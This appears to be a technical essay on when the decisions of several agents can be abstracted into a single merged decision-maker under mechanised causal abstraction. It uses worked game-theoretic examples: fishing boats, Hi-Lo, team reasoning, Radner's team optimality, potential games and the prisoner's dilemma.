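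A high-level model with only one decision-maker cannot reproduce either set. If D̃* is the only mechanism node that depends on others, its value is a function of nodes with fixed values, so the model has exactly one solution. A group with several distinguishable equilibria therefore cannot merge into one such node under this definition.

All the interventions in the definition act on mechanism nodes, and every agent who isn't part of the intervention can respond to them. An analyst who wants a forced action to take other agents by surprise must also fix those agents' policies at their old values. Mishra and colleagues also allow interventions that only some members know about, which are harder to handle. Suppose the price falls from 6 to 2 and only the first owner hears about it. She stays in port and the second owner goes out, so one boat is out. A merged decision-maker would send no boats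 if it knew about the fall and two if it didn't. The definition avoids this case because the intervention fixes D̃2 and leaves D̃1 free, and ω doesn't translate interventions of that kind.

### What the strong version adds

A strong mechanised abstraction also requires ω to reach every setting of every high-level mechanism node. For D*, this means that for every policy the analyst lists for the merged decision-maker, the members must have a pair of policies that carries it out.

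The boats meet this condition if the only policies for D* are to choose 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the analyst adds the policy "toss a coin and send out either both boats or neither". The noise terms for D1 and D2 are independent, so if the owners go out with probabilities p and q, exactly one boat goes out with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). This is zero only if both always go or both always stay, so no pair of policies matches the coin toss. The analyst must remove that policy from the list or give the owners a coin that both can see.

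Without the strong condition, the test can require very little. If ω translates no interventions, the two models only have to agree when nobody intervenes. For example, the model with D* fixed at 2 passes when the price is 6.

### A valid abstraction need not have a rational decision-maker

Whether the merged model predicts correctly is a separate question from whether D* is a rational agent in it. In the actor-critic case, for example, Jørgensen and colleagues first show that the smaller model is a strong mechanised abstraction, and then show that its remaining decision node maximises the reward.

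Suppose the two boats damage each other's nets when both are out, at a cost of 0.75 to each owner. At a price of 6, the second owner still earns 6 − 5 − 0.75 = 0.25 and goes out. The owners also behave as before at the other two prices, so the merged model in the last column of the table remains valid. But D* does not maximise the owners' joint profit, which at a price of 6 would be 3 with one boat out and is only 2.5 with two. D* is still a best-response agent for the utility P × D* − C(D*), which leaves out the damage to the nets and is not the utility of either owner.

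A merged decision-maker can also be rational within a model that is wrong. For example, one that maximises sales, P × D*, always sends out both boats, but the model is wrong at prices of 2 and 4.

Validity also doesn't determine a unique utility. A utility of 1 for the number of boats that the owners would send out at the given price, and 0 for any other number, gives the merged model the same predictions as P × D* − C(D*). Correct predictions alone therefore don't show what the group wants.

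### What happens when best responses tie

Hammond and colleagues use relations to generate policies. Jørgensen and colleagues use functions instead, and keep the rationality relation only as a standard for judging the function. This lets them state what D* does before deciding whether it is rational. But Hammond and colleagues call relations essential for modelling equilibria because agents may be indifferent.

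Suppose the price of fish can also be 5. The second owner then earns 0 whether or not he goes out. The merged decision-maker is indifferent too, since one boat gives 5 − 3 = 2 and two give 10 − 8 = 2. If the second owner's function returns "go" and the function for D* returns 1, two boats go out in one model and one in the other, so the abstraction fails even though everybody plays a best response. If the models used relations instead of functions, both would allow one or two boats, so they would match. The analyst can repair the functional version by giving D* the second owner's tie-breaking rule, but can't infer that rule from the payoffs.

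Tie-breaking also determines whether some mergers pass. In the battle of the sexes, the mixed solution can disappear, depending on how the players' functions break ties. A variable that records whether the players are together then has a single distribution, and a lone decision-maker who always keeps the pair together passes the test that uses no interventions. If the mixed solution remains, the same decision-maker fails that test.

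Other games can lose all their solutions. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. If either player's function returns anything but 1/2 when heads and tails are equally good for that player, the equations have no solution. A merged model would then also have to lack a solution, but a model of a lone decision-maker always has one.

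Jørgensen and colleagues also change which policies an agent can choose. In the earlier framework, Hammond and colleagues let an agent choose any probabilities for its actions after each observation. Jørgensen and colleagues instead give every variable a set of parameter values, each of which picks out one rule. They consider this more natural for AI agents whose strategies are neural networks. A "best response" is then the best policy in the given set. This also applies to D*, so a merged node may count as rational only because the analyst left better policies out of its set.

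### Changing rules instead of values

An intervention on a mechanism node can replace a constant with a rule. For example, setting P̃ to "2 or 6 with equal probability" is a soft intervention on the price. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if no mechanism node influences another, strong mechanised abstraction is constructive abstraction extended to soft interventions. When mechanism nodes do influence each other, strong mechanised abstraction requires more, because a change to one rule can lead agents to change theirs. Hammond and colleagues note that for a single agent with adequate memory, a soft intervention on a variable is essentially the same as an intervention on its mechanism.

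In *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022) extended abstraction to soft interventions in models without agents. They follow Beckers and Halpern in deriving ω from τ, but find that this no longer gives a unique ω when the high-level interventions are soft.

In one example, the low-level variables are whole numbers X1, X2 and X3, and the high-level model records only whether each is even. X1 and X2 are never both odd. Suppose someone makes X3 the sum of X1 and X2. The corresponding high-level rule could be "X3 is even exactly when X1 and X2 are both even or both odd" or "X3 is even exactly when X1 and X2 are both even". The usual consistency test accepts both rules because they differ only when X1 and X2 are both odd, which never happens.

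Massidda and colleagues solve this by requiring the equations to agree for every combination of values, including those that the model never produces. If X1 and X2 are both 1, their sum is 2, which is even, so only the first rule is correct. They prove that this requirement makes ω unique and, for constructive abstractions, show how to compute it. To find the new rule for a high-level variable, one translates the high-level values of its parents into any matching low-level values, runs the changed low-level equations and translates the result back.

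For example, a low-level model adds two bits and stores the sum as two binary digits, while the high-level model stores it as one number, Y3 = Y1 + Y2. A hard intervention that fixes the last digit at 1 becomes a soft intervention on the whole two-digit cluster, changing the high-level rule to Y3 = 2 × Y1 × Y2 + 1. The sum is then 3 if both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise.

Mechanised abstraction compares only solutions, so it doesn't automatically check combinations that never arise. But the analyst can often make them arise by intervening on several mechanism nodes at once. For example, setting the rules for X1 and X2 to "always 1", together with the change to X3, also rules out the second translation. This works only if ω is defined for those interventions, which the analyst decides in the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues.

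Other changes edit an existing rule, for instance by adding 1 to the value it would have given. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) call an operation that turns old rules into new ones an "interventional", and they extend exact transformations to cover interventionals. Jørgensen and colleagues draw on this work for their notation, but their interventions always set a mechanism node to a particular rule.

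### How much freedom should the intervention mapping have?

Jørgensen and colleagues require only that ω be built from a separate mapping for each high-level variable. They believe any further restrictions must come from the context, not from the definition. This is reasonable because which interventions matter depends on who will use the model. For example, a regulator who can tax fish but cannot order a particular boat to sea has no use for predictions about such orders.

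But the same freedom lets an analyst hide failures. Suppose both boat models include the owners' total profit but leave out the damage to the nets. In the merged model, profit is P × D* − C(D*). If an intervention sends out only the second owner at a price of 6, the real profit is 1, but the merged model gives 3. Beckers and Halpern's procedure translates this intervention into "send out one boat", so the merged model fails their strong test. Under the definition of Jørgensen and colleagues, the analyst can leave ω undefined for this pair of policies. Sending out only the first owner still corresponds to "send out one boat", so the model passes as a strong mechanised abstraction.

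In *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025), Jørgensen, Weichwald and Luigi Gresele had examined the similar problem of how to match actions in the world with interventions in a model. If the model's own notion of intervention determines which actions count as interventions, every causal model that fits the data without interventions is also valid under interventions. They call this interpretation circular and study five alternatives that allow an experiment to prove a model wrong. Leaving ω undefined wherever the merged model fails is circular in the same way.

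A mapping that covers every intervention can still make the test trivial if it is complicated enough. Suppose the owners' costs can change as well, and each pair of costs must translate into a utility for D*. The analyst could work out how many boats the owners would send out at each price, then give D* a utility of 1 for that number and 0 for every other. This works for any group whose behaviour at each known price is unique, even if its members get on badly. Requiring ω to reach every high-level setting doesn't help, because the analyst can restrict those settings to the utilities that ω produces. The predictions are correct, but the analyst had to solve the low-level game to obtain them.

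Neural network researchers have run into a version of this problem with mappings between values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm if the mapping can be non-linear. Even in networks with random, untrained weights, non-linear mappings scored above 80% on a standard measure of how well a network and an algorithm match under intervention. Allowing only linear mappings removes the problem but may miss information that a network stores non-linearly.

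For merged decisions, the analyst can limit the form of the group's utility and test ω on interventions that weren't used to choose it. In their voting experiment, Jørgensen and colleagues give every country a utility of the same simple form as its citizens', fit ω to one set of interventions and measure the errors on another.

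## Do agents with one shared goal always merge into one decision-maker?

Merging can fail even when agents want exactly the same thing, which seems like the easiest case because nobody has to decide whose utility the group should have. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of this, a game in which two agents each pick 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the resulting cell.

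| | Agent 2 picks 0 | Agent 2 picks 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 picks 1 | 0 | 2 |

Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. *Explaining Strategic Coordination* (Colman, Pulford and Lawrence, 2014) illustrates it with tennis partners who haven't discussed the next serve. The server can aim wide or down the centre, and the partner has to prepare for one or the other. They are twice as likely to win the point if both choose wide as if both choose centre, and they cannot win it if their choices differ.

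In the merged model, the value of D* is the pair of actions. The mappings τ and ω leave everything unchanged, so the translation loses no information. The merged decision-maker compares the four pairs and picks (1, 1). The two separate agents can also settle on (0, 0), because neither gains by switching alone. The low-level model therefore has two solutions, (0, 0) with a payoff of 1 and (1, 1) with a payoff of 2, while the high-level model has only (1, 1). Mechanised abstraction compares whole sets of solutions, so the merger fails.

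If one pair is better than all the others, it is always an equilibrium, because no agent can raise the shared payoff by deviating from it. The merged decision-maker's choice is therefore always among the low-level solutions, and the merger fails only because there are others. One payoff function with an extra equilibrium is enough to make the merger fail, because an intervention can change the payoffs. For example, if the payoff is the number of agents who pick 1, both models have (1, 1) as their only solution, but they stop agreeing when an intervention replaces these payoffs with the ones in the table.

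### First-mover rationality

Jørgensen and colleagues restore the merger by changing how the agents reason. Under first-mover rationality, agent 1 asks what each action would yield if agent 2 responded to it. Picking 0 would lead agent 2 to pick 0, for a payoff of 1, while picking 1 would lead to a payoff of 2, so agent 1 picks 1. Agent 2 reasons the same way, so (1, 1) is the only solution, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the merged model is a strong mechanised abstraction.

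This conclusion also requires an assumption about ties. Suppose someone raises the payoff at (0, 0) to 2. Either action can then lead to a payoff of 2, so first-mover rationality allows both. If agent 1's function returns 0 and agent 2's returns 1, they get nothing, while the merged decision-maker still gets 2. Since ω covers this payoff function too, the abstraction fails. The agents need a common rule, such as choosing the first optimal pair on an agreed list and each playing their part in it, and D* has to use the same list.

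The repair also depends on what each agent believes about the other. Agent 1 correctly believes that agent 2 wants the shared payoff, but is wrong about how agent 2 chooses. It expects agent 2 to best-respond to its action, when agent 2 is also a first mover and picks 1 whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1 still predicts agent 2's action correctly. But if someone fixed agent 2's policy at 0, agent 1 would still pick 1 and both would get nothing, whereas an ordinary best responder would switch to 0.

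In this game, only one agent needs to reason as a first mover to rule out (0, 0). If agent 1 does so and agent 2 plays a best response, agent 1 picks 1 and agent 2 also picks 1, so agent 1 is right to assume that agent 2 will respond. But if each agent believes that the other isn't an agent and won't respond, first-mover rationality reduces to best response, and (0, 0) is a solution again.

With three agents, the definition assumes part of the coordination it is supposed to produce. Suppose the payoff is 2 if all three pick 1, 1 if all three pick 0, and 0 otherwise. If agent 1 picks 1, the other two might both pick 1, but they might also both pick 0, since neither could then raise the payoff above 0 by switching alone. The definition lets agent 1 count on the response with the higher payoff, so it assumes that agents 2 and 3 will coordinate on 1.

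Even with two agents, the reasoning nearly presupposes the merger. When the payoff is shared, finding the action that gives the highest payoff once the other agent best-responds is the same calculation as finding the best pair of actions and doing one's part. Each agent therefore solves the merged decision-maker's problem separately. The repair shows that a group of such agents can merge, but not why agents would reason this way.

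Colman and Bacharach (1997) had earlier proposed the Stackelberg heuristic as a psychological explanation of coordination. They prove that it leads to the best equilibrium in every game where one outcome is best for everybody. They suggest that the heuristic may be justified by evidential reasoning, in which a player treats her own choice as evidence of what a similar player will choose. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, reply that most decision theorists reject such reasoning because it treats a correlation as a cause. In a later version of the heuristic, players act as though others could anticipate their choices but need not believe it. This avoids the false belief but still gives them no reason to act this way.

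There is some evidence that people use the Stackelberg heuristic. In *Stackelberg Reasoning in Mixed-Motive Games*, Colman and Stirk (1998) had 100 people play twelve types of two-player game. In the nine games where the heuristic leads to an equilibrium, players significantly preferred the actions it selects. However, one of the nine is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so ordinary best-response reasoning also leads to defection.

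### Person-by-person and team optimality

Economists and control theorists studied shared goals long before anyone applied causal abstraction to them. *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (2023) traces team decision theory to Jacob Marschak, who wanted to analyse agents that share a cost function but act separately. A set of policies is person-by-person optimal if no agent can lower the expected cost by changing only its own policy, which makes it a Nash equilibrium of the game with a shared cost. It is team optimal if no joint change can lower the cost, and this is what a merged optimiser would choose. In Hi-Lo, with cost defined as negative payoff, (0, 0) is person-by-person optimal but not team optimal.

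In 1962, Roy Radner found conditions under which the two kinds of optimum coincide. Suppose two caretakers each control the heating in one of two adjoining rooms. The first room should be at 18 degrees and the second at 24, but a difference between them wastes heat through the wall. If x and y are the temperatures, the caretakers share the cost

C = (x − 18)² + (y − 24)² + (x − y)².

For a given y, the first caretaker does best to set x = (18 + y)/2. For a given x, the second does best to set y = (24 + x)/2. Only x = 20 and y = 22 satisfy both equations, and the cost there is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. A manager who controls both rooms solves the same two equations and picks the same temperatures. Keeping the rooms at 18 and 24 costs 36, and setting both to 21 costs 18.

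The caretakers can also reach this point by adjusting in turn. If they start at 18 and 24, the first moves to 21, the second to 22.5, the first to 20.25 and the second to 22.125, and their settings converge to 20 and 22. The two models still agree if someone changes the target temperatures or puts a different positive weight on the wasted heat, so for this family of costs the caretakers merge into a single manager.

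Radner's theorem, as *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) presents it, requires the cost to be convex and differentiable in all the actions together. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. When a convex cost is also differentiable, it is at its global minimum if no small change to any single action would lower it. The theorem has other technical conditions, one of which fails in some applications. Krainak and colleagues later relaxed these conditions.

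Smoothness matters because agents can get stuck at a kink. Suppose two workers set the heights x and y of the ends of a shelf, and both want to minimize the cost 3|x − y| + |x + y − 2|, which is convex but has kinks. At x = y = 0 the cost is 2. If one worker raises an end by 0.1, the cost goes up to 2.2 because the shelf tilts. Neither worker can lower the cost alone, but it falls to 0 if both raise their ends by 1.

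A cost that is convex in each agent's own action is also not enough. Suppose a difference between the rooms is useful, and the last term of the caretakers' cost becomes −0.75(x − y)². Each caretaker still has a single best response to the other's choice, and x = 27 and y = 15 are best responses to each other, with a cost of 54. But if the caretakers move to 28 and 14 together, the cost falls to 53, and it keeps falling as the temperatures move further apart. The caretakers therefore have a person-by-person optimum, although the manager has no optimum.

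Hi-Lo fails the convexity condition, and letting the agents randomise doesn't fix this. If they pick 1 with probabilities p and q, their expected payoff is the smooth function 3pq − p − q + 1. Colman and colleagues note that the game then has a third equilibrium, where each agent picks 1 with probability 1/3. The expected payoff there is 2/3. Neither agent can raise it alone, but it rises to 0.68 if both pick 1 with probability 0.4.

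Even when every person-by-person optimum is team optimal, the agents may not merge. Suppose two agents choose x and y to minimize (x + y − 4)². Every pair that adds up to 4 is both an equilibrium and a team optimum, so the low-level model has infinitely many solutions, while a merged decision-maker's function returns only one pair. A strictly convex objective avoids this problem because its optimum is unique. Alternatively, the analyst can let D* record only the sum, which is 4 in every solution.

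Later results cover more cases. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) requires the cost function to be convex on average, given everything the agents together observe, but not in every state of the world. *Centralized Versus Decentralized Team Games of Distributed Stochastic Differential Decision Systems* (2013) proves a similar result for systems that change over time under random disturbances. When agents have private observations, each agent's policy depends on what that agent sees, and the merged decision-maker must not use information that no single agent has.

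### Selection rules, messages and leaders

If the payoffs don't rule out the surplus equilibria, something else in the low-level model has to, such as a selection rule. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed, as an additional axiom of rationality, that players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than the rest. Gold and Colman note that Harsanyi and Selten regarded this as a temporary workaround, because it assumes the behaviour that needs explaining.

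The rule cannot be part of the agents' best-response functions, because an agent who plays best responses must pick 0 whenever the other agent's policy is to pick 0. So the analyst has to add a separate step that selects one solution after every intervention. The merged model then works for Hi-Lo, but when two equilibria are equally good, the analyst must also specify which one to select.

Another selection rule, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that is costlier for a player to leave alone. In two-player games one multiplies the players' losses from deviating. In Hi-Lo this gives 2 × 2 = 4 for (1, 1) and 1 × 1 = 1 for (0, 0), so both rules select (1, 1). They always agree when two agents with two actions each share one payoff, but they can disagree if the payoffs differ. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt a stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the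 hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stags and 7 × 7 = 49 for hares, so risk dominance selects the equilibrium that is worse for both. (A potential function can sometimes stand in for a shared payoff in such games.)

A second option is to let the agents talk. If agent 1 announces an action before both choose, the low-level model needs a message variable, an arrow from the message to agent 2's decision, and a mechanism node for agent 1's rule for choosing messages. But the surplus equilibrium remains, because both agents can pick 0 whatever the message is, and neither would gain by being the only one to act on it. To rule it out, the analyst must also assume that agent 2 believes the message.

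Robert Aumann argued that such trust may be misplaced. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who plans to hunt hares gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if the other hunts hares, so he would promise to hunt the stag whatever he planned to do. According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi abandoned the payoff-dominance axiom because of this argument. The argument is weaker in Hi-Lo, where an agent who plans to pick 0 wants the other to pick 0 too and has no motive to mislead. Agents with a shared payoff therefore have more reason to believe each other.

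The third option is to have a leader. Suppose agent 1 moves first and agent 2 sees agent 1's choice before choosing. The low-level model gains an arrow from D1 to D2, and agent 2's policy must now specify a response to each of agent 1's actions. If agent 2 copies agent 1, then agent 1 picks 1. But the outcome (0, 0) is still possible in equilibrium. If agent 2's policy is "always pick 0", agent 1's best choice is 0, and agent 2 loses nothing by this policy because agent 1 never picks 1.

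We can remove this equilibrium by requiring subgame perfection, which Jørgensen and colleagues mention as an alternative to best response. Agent 2 must then respond well even to moves that agent 1 doesn't make, so only copying remains and the outcome is (1, 1). Both changes are necessary, because subgame perfection alone doesn't remove any equilibrium when the agents move at the same time.

### Asking what "we" should do

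In standard game theory, each agent asks "What should I do?" In Hi-Lo, the answer depends on what the other agent will do, which depends on what that agent expects. Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden suggested that people can use team reasoning and ask "What should we do?" instead. The answer in Hi-Lo is (1, 1), and each agent then does its part.

Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set this out as an argument. Its premises are that an agent belongs to a group, and that it is common knowledge in the group that every member identifies with the group, that every member wants to maximise the same payoff function, and that only one combination of actions does so. The agent concludes that it should do its part of that combination. Identifying with a group means thinking of it as a unit that acts for a single objective. If two combinations tie for best, the argument gives no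 conclusion.

Gold and Colman explain why caring more about each other cannot replace this change of question. Suppose each player gives some weight to her own payoff and the rest to the other's. In Hi-Lo the two payoffs are always equal, so any weighted average of them equals the original payoff, and both equilibria remain. On the standard assumptions, agents can agree completely about what they want and still have no reason to expect each other to pick 1.

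The analyst can include team reasoning in the low-level model by replacing each best-response function with one that takes the payoff function as input, finds the best pair and returns the agent's own part. For two agents with a unique best pair, this produces the same behaviour as first-mover rationality. It assumes coordination more openly, since it puts the merged decision-maker's reasoning into every agent. Gold and Colman see team reasoning as a legitimate extension of game theory, because instrumental reasoning always starts from some unit of agency and the standard theory doesn't show that this unit must be an individual.

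Whether anyone has a reason to identify with a group is a separate question. Bacharach treated group identification as a psychological process outside rational choice. Sugden thought people may choose to identify with a group but rationality doesn't require them to. The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to determine which unit of agency to adopt, but Gold and Colman doubt that instrumental rationality can settle this and think moral arguments are more promising.

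Bacharach also considered groups in which each person reasons as a team member only with some probability. Suppose each player independently does so with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks 0. If team reasoners pick 1, the expected payoff is 0.64 × 2 + 0.04 × 1 = 1.32, compared with 1 if they pick 0. But the players then choose different actions with probability 0.32, which a merged optimiser would never do. If the probability of team reasoning is 0.4, the same plan gives an expected payoff of only 0.68, so team reasoners do better to pick 0 too.

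In Sugden's later work, a team may settle on any convention that gives each member more than they could guarantee alone. Gold and Colman note that (0, 0) can meet this standard in Hi-Lo. This version of team reasoning therefore does not rule out the surplus equilibrium.

Colman and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 96% of Hi-Lo players coordinated on the better equilibrium. This supports a merged model of people playing that game, but it doesn't show how they reason, and different kinds of reasoning can lead to different choices when the payoffs change.

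For example, a player might assume that the other picks at random. Picking 1 in Hi-Lo then yields 1 on average and picking 0 yields 1/2, so two such players coordinate on (1, 1). But they can fail to coordinate on the best outcome if the shared payoffs are 6 at (1, 1), 4 at (0, 0), 3 if only agent 2 picks 1, and 0 if only agent 1 does. Agent 1 expects 3 from picking 1 and 3.5 from picking 0, so it picks 0. Agent 2 expects 4.5 from picking 1 and 2 from picking 0, so it picks 1. They get 3, while team reasoners would both pick 1 and get 6.

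Colman and colleagues compared these explanations in two experiments, using games without an obvious best outcome. Players most commonly assumed that their partner would choose at random, especially in the more complicated games, and they often tried to avoid the worst payoff. First-mover-style reasoning was fairly common in the simpler games, and team reasoning occurred in both kinds. Most players considered at least two of these approaches before choosing, so a merged optimiser that predicts their choices in Hi-Lo may well fail when the payoffs change.

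## Can agents with different payoffs be merged, and what goal does the merged node have?

Agents who want different things can still behave like one decision-maker. A monopolist maximises profit, and a competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare. *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?* (Slade, 1994) derives conditions under which a few rival firms, the case between these extremes, act as if one agent were maximising a "fictitious" objective.

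Suppose two firms choose outputs x and y, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 − x − y. Firm 1 earns x(12 − x − y), so its best response is x = (12 − y)/2, and firm 2's is y = (12 − x)/2. Both firms produce 4. Their total of 8 is more than the 6 that would maximise their joint profit and less than the 12 that would be best for firms and customers together. But the pair (4, 4) does maximise

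φ = 12(x + y) − x² − y² − xy.

When either firm changes its output, φ changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit.

### Potential functions and the cycle test

Monderer and Shapley (1996) call a function with this property an exact potential. It must satisfy

φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every two actions aᵢ and aᵢ′ of that agent, and all actions a₋ᵢ of the others. A game that has such a function is an exact potential game.

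One can test whether a potential exists by letting the agents change their actions one at a time until they return to the joint action they started from, and adding up the change in the moving agent's payoff at each step. If a potential exists, the sum is zero, because φ has returned to its starting value. Conversely, if the sum is zero around every such cycle, one can build the potential by giving one joint action the value 0 and adding up the changes along any route to each of the others, since every route gives the same total. Monderer and Shapley show that it is enough to check four-step cycles, in which two agents each switch and then switch back. The potential is unique up to an added constant.

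A joint action that maximises φ is always a Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that benefited an agent would also raise φ. More generally, *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) explains that a potential game has the same equilibria as the game in which every agent receives φ. If the game is finite and agents keep improving their own payoffs one at a time, they must eventually reach an equilibrium, because each improvement raises φ.

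A potential therefore turns the problem into one with a shared payoff, which can have equilibria that a merged decision-maker would not choose. The Stag Hunt from the previous section has a potential φ of 1 if both hunt the stag, 7 if both hunt hares and 0 if they split up. Both joint hunts are equilibria, but a merged node that maximises φ picks the hares, which are worse for both hunters than the stag. In the battle of the sexes, φ is 2 whenever the players attend the same event, so the merged node is indifferent between the two events.

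Slade also found that equilibria that do not maximise the objective are generically unstable. This result doesn't rule out the extra equilibrium in the Stag Hunt, because two hunters who both hunt the stag are at a local peak of φ, and neither gains by switching alone. The two firms are easier to merge because their potential is strictly concave, which makes its maximum the only equilibrium.

### What the merged node wants in the prisoner's dilemma

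In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Starting from mutual cooperation, player 1 gains 2 by defecting, and player 2 then gains 1 by defecting too. Player 1 then loses 1 by going back to cooperating, and player 2 loses 2 by doing the same. These changes sum to 2 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 0, so the game has a potential. The potential is 0 at mutual cooperation, 2 if exactly one player defects, and 3 at mutual defection.

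If D* records both actions and the merged node maximises φ, the merged node chooses mutual defection. This is also the only equilibrium, because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does. The two models therefore agree when nobody intervenes and when someone sets both players' policies. This result and the later steps that apply potentials to mergers are inferences from the definition of mechanised abstraction. Jørgensen and colleagues do not state them.

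So the merged node's utility is highest for mutual defection and lowest for mutual cooperation, although both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. This utility correctly summarizes the players' incentives to switch, but it is a poor guide to what is good for them.

### The payoffs that the potential leaves out

Each player's payoff equals the potential plus a term that depends only on what the other player does. The term is 3 if the other cooperates and −2 if the other defects. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the potential is 2, so the defector gets 2 + 3 = 5 and the cooperator gets 2 − 2 = 0.

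A player cannot influence the part of their payoff that depends only on the others' actions, so it has no effect on their choice. *Decomposition of games* (2019) calls a game "nonstrategic" if every player's payoff depends only on the others' actions. Candogan and colleagues show that adding such a game to another leaves the equilibria unchanged but can make them more or less efficient. A suitable nonstrategic game can even make the equilibria coincide with the outcomes that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else.

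The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this can matter. Suppose the term is 3 whether or not the other player defects.

| Outcome | Potential | Payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoffs if the extra term is always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only player 1 defects | 2 | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Only player 2 defects | 2 | 0, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |

Both games have the same potential and the same merged model. The merged node chooses an outcome that the players in the first game would sign a contract to prevent, but that is best for everybody in the second. An analyst who has only D* and φ can't tell which game the players are in, so can't tell whether they are doing well.

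The analyst can avoid this loss by keeping the two payoffs in the high-level model as ordinary outcomes. The model then predicts that D* will be mutual defection and that each player will get 1. But those payoffs can only be results of the group's choice, because the group's goal is still φ.

### Which payoff changes can the merged model handle?

A mechanised abstraction must still predict correctly after every payoff intervention that ω translates. If the merged node's utility is the game's potential function, ω can cover only interventions that leave the game with a potential and do not create equilibria that the merged node would not choose.

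Suppose each player pays a fine t for defecting. A player then gains 2 − t by defecting against a cooperator and 1 − t by defecting against a defector. The new potential is φ minus t times the number of defectors, and we let D* record only that number.

| Fine | Potential with 0, 1 and 2 defectors | Merged node chooses | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 3 | 2 defectors | Both defect |
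| 1.5 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 1 defector | One defects |
| 3 | 0, −1, −3 | 0 defectors | Both cooperate |

A fine of 1.5 gives two equilibria, which differ only in who defects. Both translate to D* = 1, so the merger is valid as long as the players can't randomise. If they can, a third equilibrium exists in which each player defects with probability 1/2, and the merger fails for every fine between 1 and 2.

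The fines also narrow down which utility the merged node can have. Without payoff interventions, every utility that ranks mutual defection first predicts the same choice. With fines, the players go from two defectors to one when the fine passes 1, and from one to none when it passes 2. If the group's utility is a fixed function of the number of defectors, minus the fines paid, then the second defection must be worth 1 to the group and the first must be worth 2. This again gives the values 0, 2 and 3 for zero, one and two defectors. Under that assumption, the potential is the only utility that fits, apart from an added constant.

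Other interventions also leave the game with a potential. A payment that depends only on the other player's action leaves φ unchanged, and an equal bonus to both players adds the amount each receives to φ. In the example with two firms, a tax of 3 per unit on firm 1 subtracts 3x from φ. The maximum of φ moves from (4, 4) to (2, 5), which is also the firms' new equilibrium. A merged node that maximised joint profit would instead shut down firm 1 and have firm 2 produce 6.

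But most changes to individual payoffs destroy an exact potential. If player 1's payoff for defecting alone rises from 5 to 7, the changes around the cycle add up to 4 + 1 − 1 − 2 = 2, and an exact potential requires them to add up to zero. ω therefore has to exclude this change, even though both players still defect and the old merged model would have been right. A two-player game with two actions each has to satisfy only one such condition. With ten actions each, Candogan and colleagues' formulas imply 81 independent conditions, which an arbitrary change to the payoffs will almost never satisfy.

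Doubling all of player 1's payoffs, which is only a change of units, doesn't change what either player would choose. But the sum around the cycle becomes 4 + 1 − 2 − 2 = 1, so the game no longer has an exact potential. Monderer and Shapley also define weaker kinds of potential. A weighted potential matches each agent's payoff changes after they are divided by a positive number specific to that agent, which fixes the problem with units. An ordinal potential only has to rise exactly when the deviating agent's payoff rises. Either kind is enough to find the equilibria in which no agent randomises, though the sizes of the differences in an ordinal potential are meaningless.

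If a game is close to a potential game, players can gain little by deviating from the merged node's choice. Candogan and colleagues prove that when two games' payoffs differ by at most ε everywhere, no player can gain more than 2ε in one game by deviating from an equilibrium of the other. Suppose player 1's payoff for defecting alone is 5.4. Changing every payoff in the table by 0.05 gives a game with an exact potential, so at the joint action that maximises that potential, neither player could gain more than 0.1 in the original game by switching. This small incentive to deviate doesn't guarantee that the players' actual choices are near the prediction.

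One technical restriction on such a merger is that the two players' payoff functions must belong to the same cluster, because whether a potential exists depends on both functions together. If each function had its own mapping, ω could not allow a payoff function in some combinations and exclude it in others.

Second, τ cannot translate payoffs into values of the potential. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives payoffs of 3 and 3, which τ would have to map to 0. Adding 2 to every payoff leaves the potential unchanged, but mutual defection then also gives payoffs of 3 and 3, so τ would have to map the same payoffs to 3 as well. The analyst can instead let ω compute the group's utility function from the members' payoff functions and compare only the actions in the two models. Jørgensen and colleagues do something similar in their voting experiment, where they test whether the high-level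 model predicts each country's pollution but do not compare utilities.

### Matching pennies and the goal that predicts nothing

In matching pennies, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1 if the coins match, and the reverse happens if they differ. Starting from two heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, and player 1 then gains 2 by also switching to tails. Player 2 gains 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same, which returns them to two heads. The four gains sum to 8 rather than 0, so the game has no potential function.

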